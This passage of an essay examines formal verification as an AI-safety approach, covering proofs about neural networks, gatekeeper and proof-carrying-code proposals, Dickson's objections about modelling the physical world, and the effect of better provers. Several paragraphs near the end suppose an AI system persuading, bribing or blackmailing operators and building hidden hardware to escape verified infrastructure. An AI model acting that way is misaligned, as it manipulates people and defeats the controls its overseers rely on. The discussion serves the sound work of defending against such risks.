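Later tools can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for a narrower property called local robustness. They prove that the network gives the same label to one image and to every other image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small number δ. This rules out one kind of attack on that image, but it does not show that the label is right, and each new image needs its own proof.

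Results for transformers, the type of network behind language models, are more modest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters. Even a tool that could handle them would need a formal property to prove, and nobody knows how to express "never helps anyone build a weapon" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

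Supporters of proof largely accept this limit. The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised the wider proposals in a talk, and in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Omohundro, replying to his point about networks' weights, agreed that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical and said this is why he proposes gatekeepers.

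Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary, verifiable code. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues did this in 2024 for small networks on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Translating between human languages is a very different kind of skill, since nobody has written good rules for it by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may have to reach human level before it can turn all its own knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late.

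### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) are about the physical world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to start from. Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together provide such rules for everyday conditions, and that engineers have reliable simplified models for their own fields.

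Other participants in the discussion answered that someone can know the basic laws without being able to derive what follows from them. One argued that a person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without seeing experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for world models that provably simplify the laws of physics, but they expect the computation to be immense. Omohundro's better argument is that engineers don't work from basic laws either. A bridge designer does not derive the strength of steel from particle physics, though the designer's guarantee then depends on measurements.

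Dickson next objects that even with complete rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. To predict what a virus will do to a patient, for example, a model would need facts about that patient's cells. Omohundro proposes designing systems whose safety does not depend on such facts. The synthesiser with an approved list needs no model of the human body, because the proof only has to show that the machine keeps to the list. The proof is feasible because it leaves the biological judgement to the board, which has no proof that its list is safe.

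Dickson also points out that engineers have known about these practical limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them. Omohundro accepts that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he expects AI to quickly make formal methods more necessary, because attackers will be more dangerous, and more practical, because proofs will be easier to produce. The results of 2026 support his view that proofs will get easier, but they do not address Dickson's points about the physical world.

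A programmer who commented on Dickson's essay described a further difficulty that arises even when everything involved is software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and trigger an unknown bug. Proving that this never happens would require the code of every system the program might contact. Omohundro would instead verify the database, so that no request could harm it. That would protect only verified systems, leaving most of the world's software unprotected until someone verified it.

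Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that AI systems are most dangerous if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such systems could exist only if accurate world models were possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of just one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. An attacker can also learn by trial and error. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

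People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow a whole set of possible human behaviours and require a proof of safety for all of them. For the synthesiser, no proof is possible if the set includes an operator who adds a dangerous sequence to the approved list. If the set leaves out that operator, the proof does not cover an AI system that persuades an operator to add one. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly worry that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, so they want hardware to enforce the launch rules.

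An AI system could also avoid the protected machines. When a critic suggested that it might build its own hardware in a hidden place, Omohundro called the problem potentially huge. The designs he favours require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger before that infrastructure exists. He has also warned that small models on ordinary phones may soon be able to cause harm, which would make controlling AI through a few large data centres less effective.

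### What better provers have changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described four steps in producing proof-carrying code: discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. They considered the last two the hardest. For example, a team of specialists had spent about 20 person-years verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which had fewer than 9,000 lines of C. AI systems now write code easily and can prove much of it correct, so writing the specification has become a bottleneck for ordinary software.

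Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree. When Ye and colleagues built their benchmark, they let agents submit proofs that no program could satisfy a specification, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A prover can find such contradictions, but it cannot detect that a consistent specification describes the wrong behaviour. If an AI system also writes the specification, people have to trust its judgement again or check the specification themselves.

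Better provers are therefore most useful where a short specification covers most of what people care about. Secure messaging is a good example, because cryptographers have spent decades defining exactly what an attacker must not be able to learn. Lean FRO (2026) describes Signal Shot, a partnership with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal messaging app's protocol and Rust code in Lean. Success would make the app much harder to attack, but someone could still read messages on an unlocked phone.

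A prover from 2026 could probably write the DNA synthesiser's control software and prove that it follows the list, since comparing sequences is simple for a program. The biosafety board would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and engineers would have to test whether the valves and casing behave as the world model assumes. Older synthesisers without these controls would remain dangerous until governments took them out of use.
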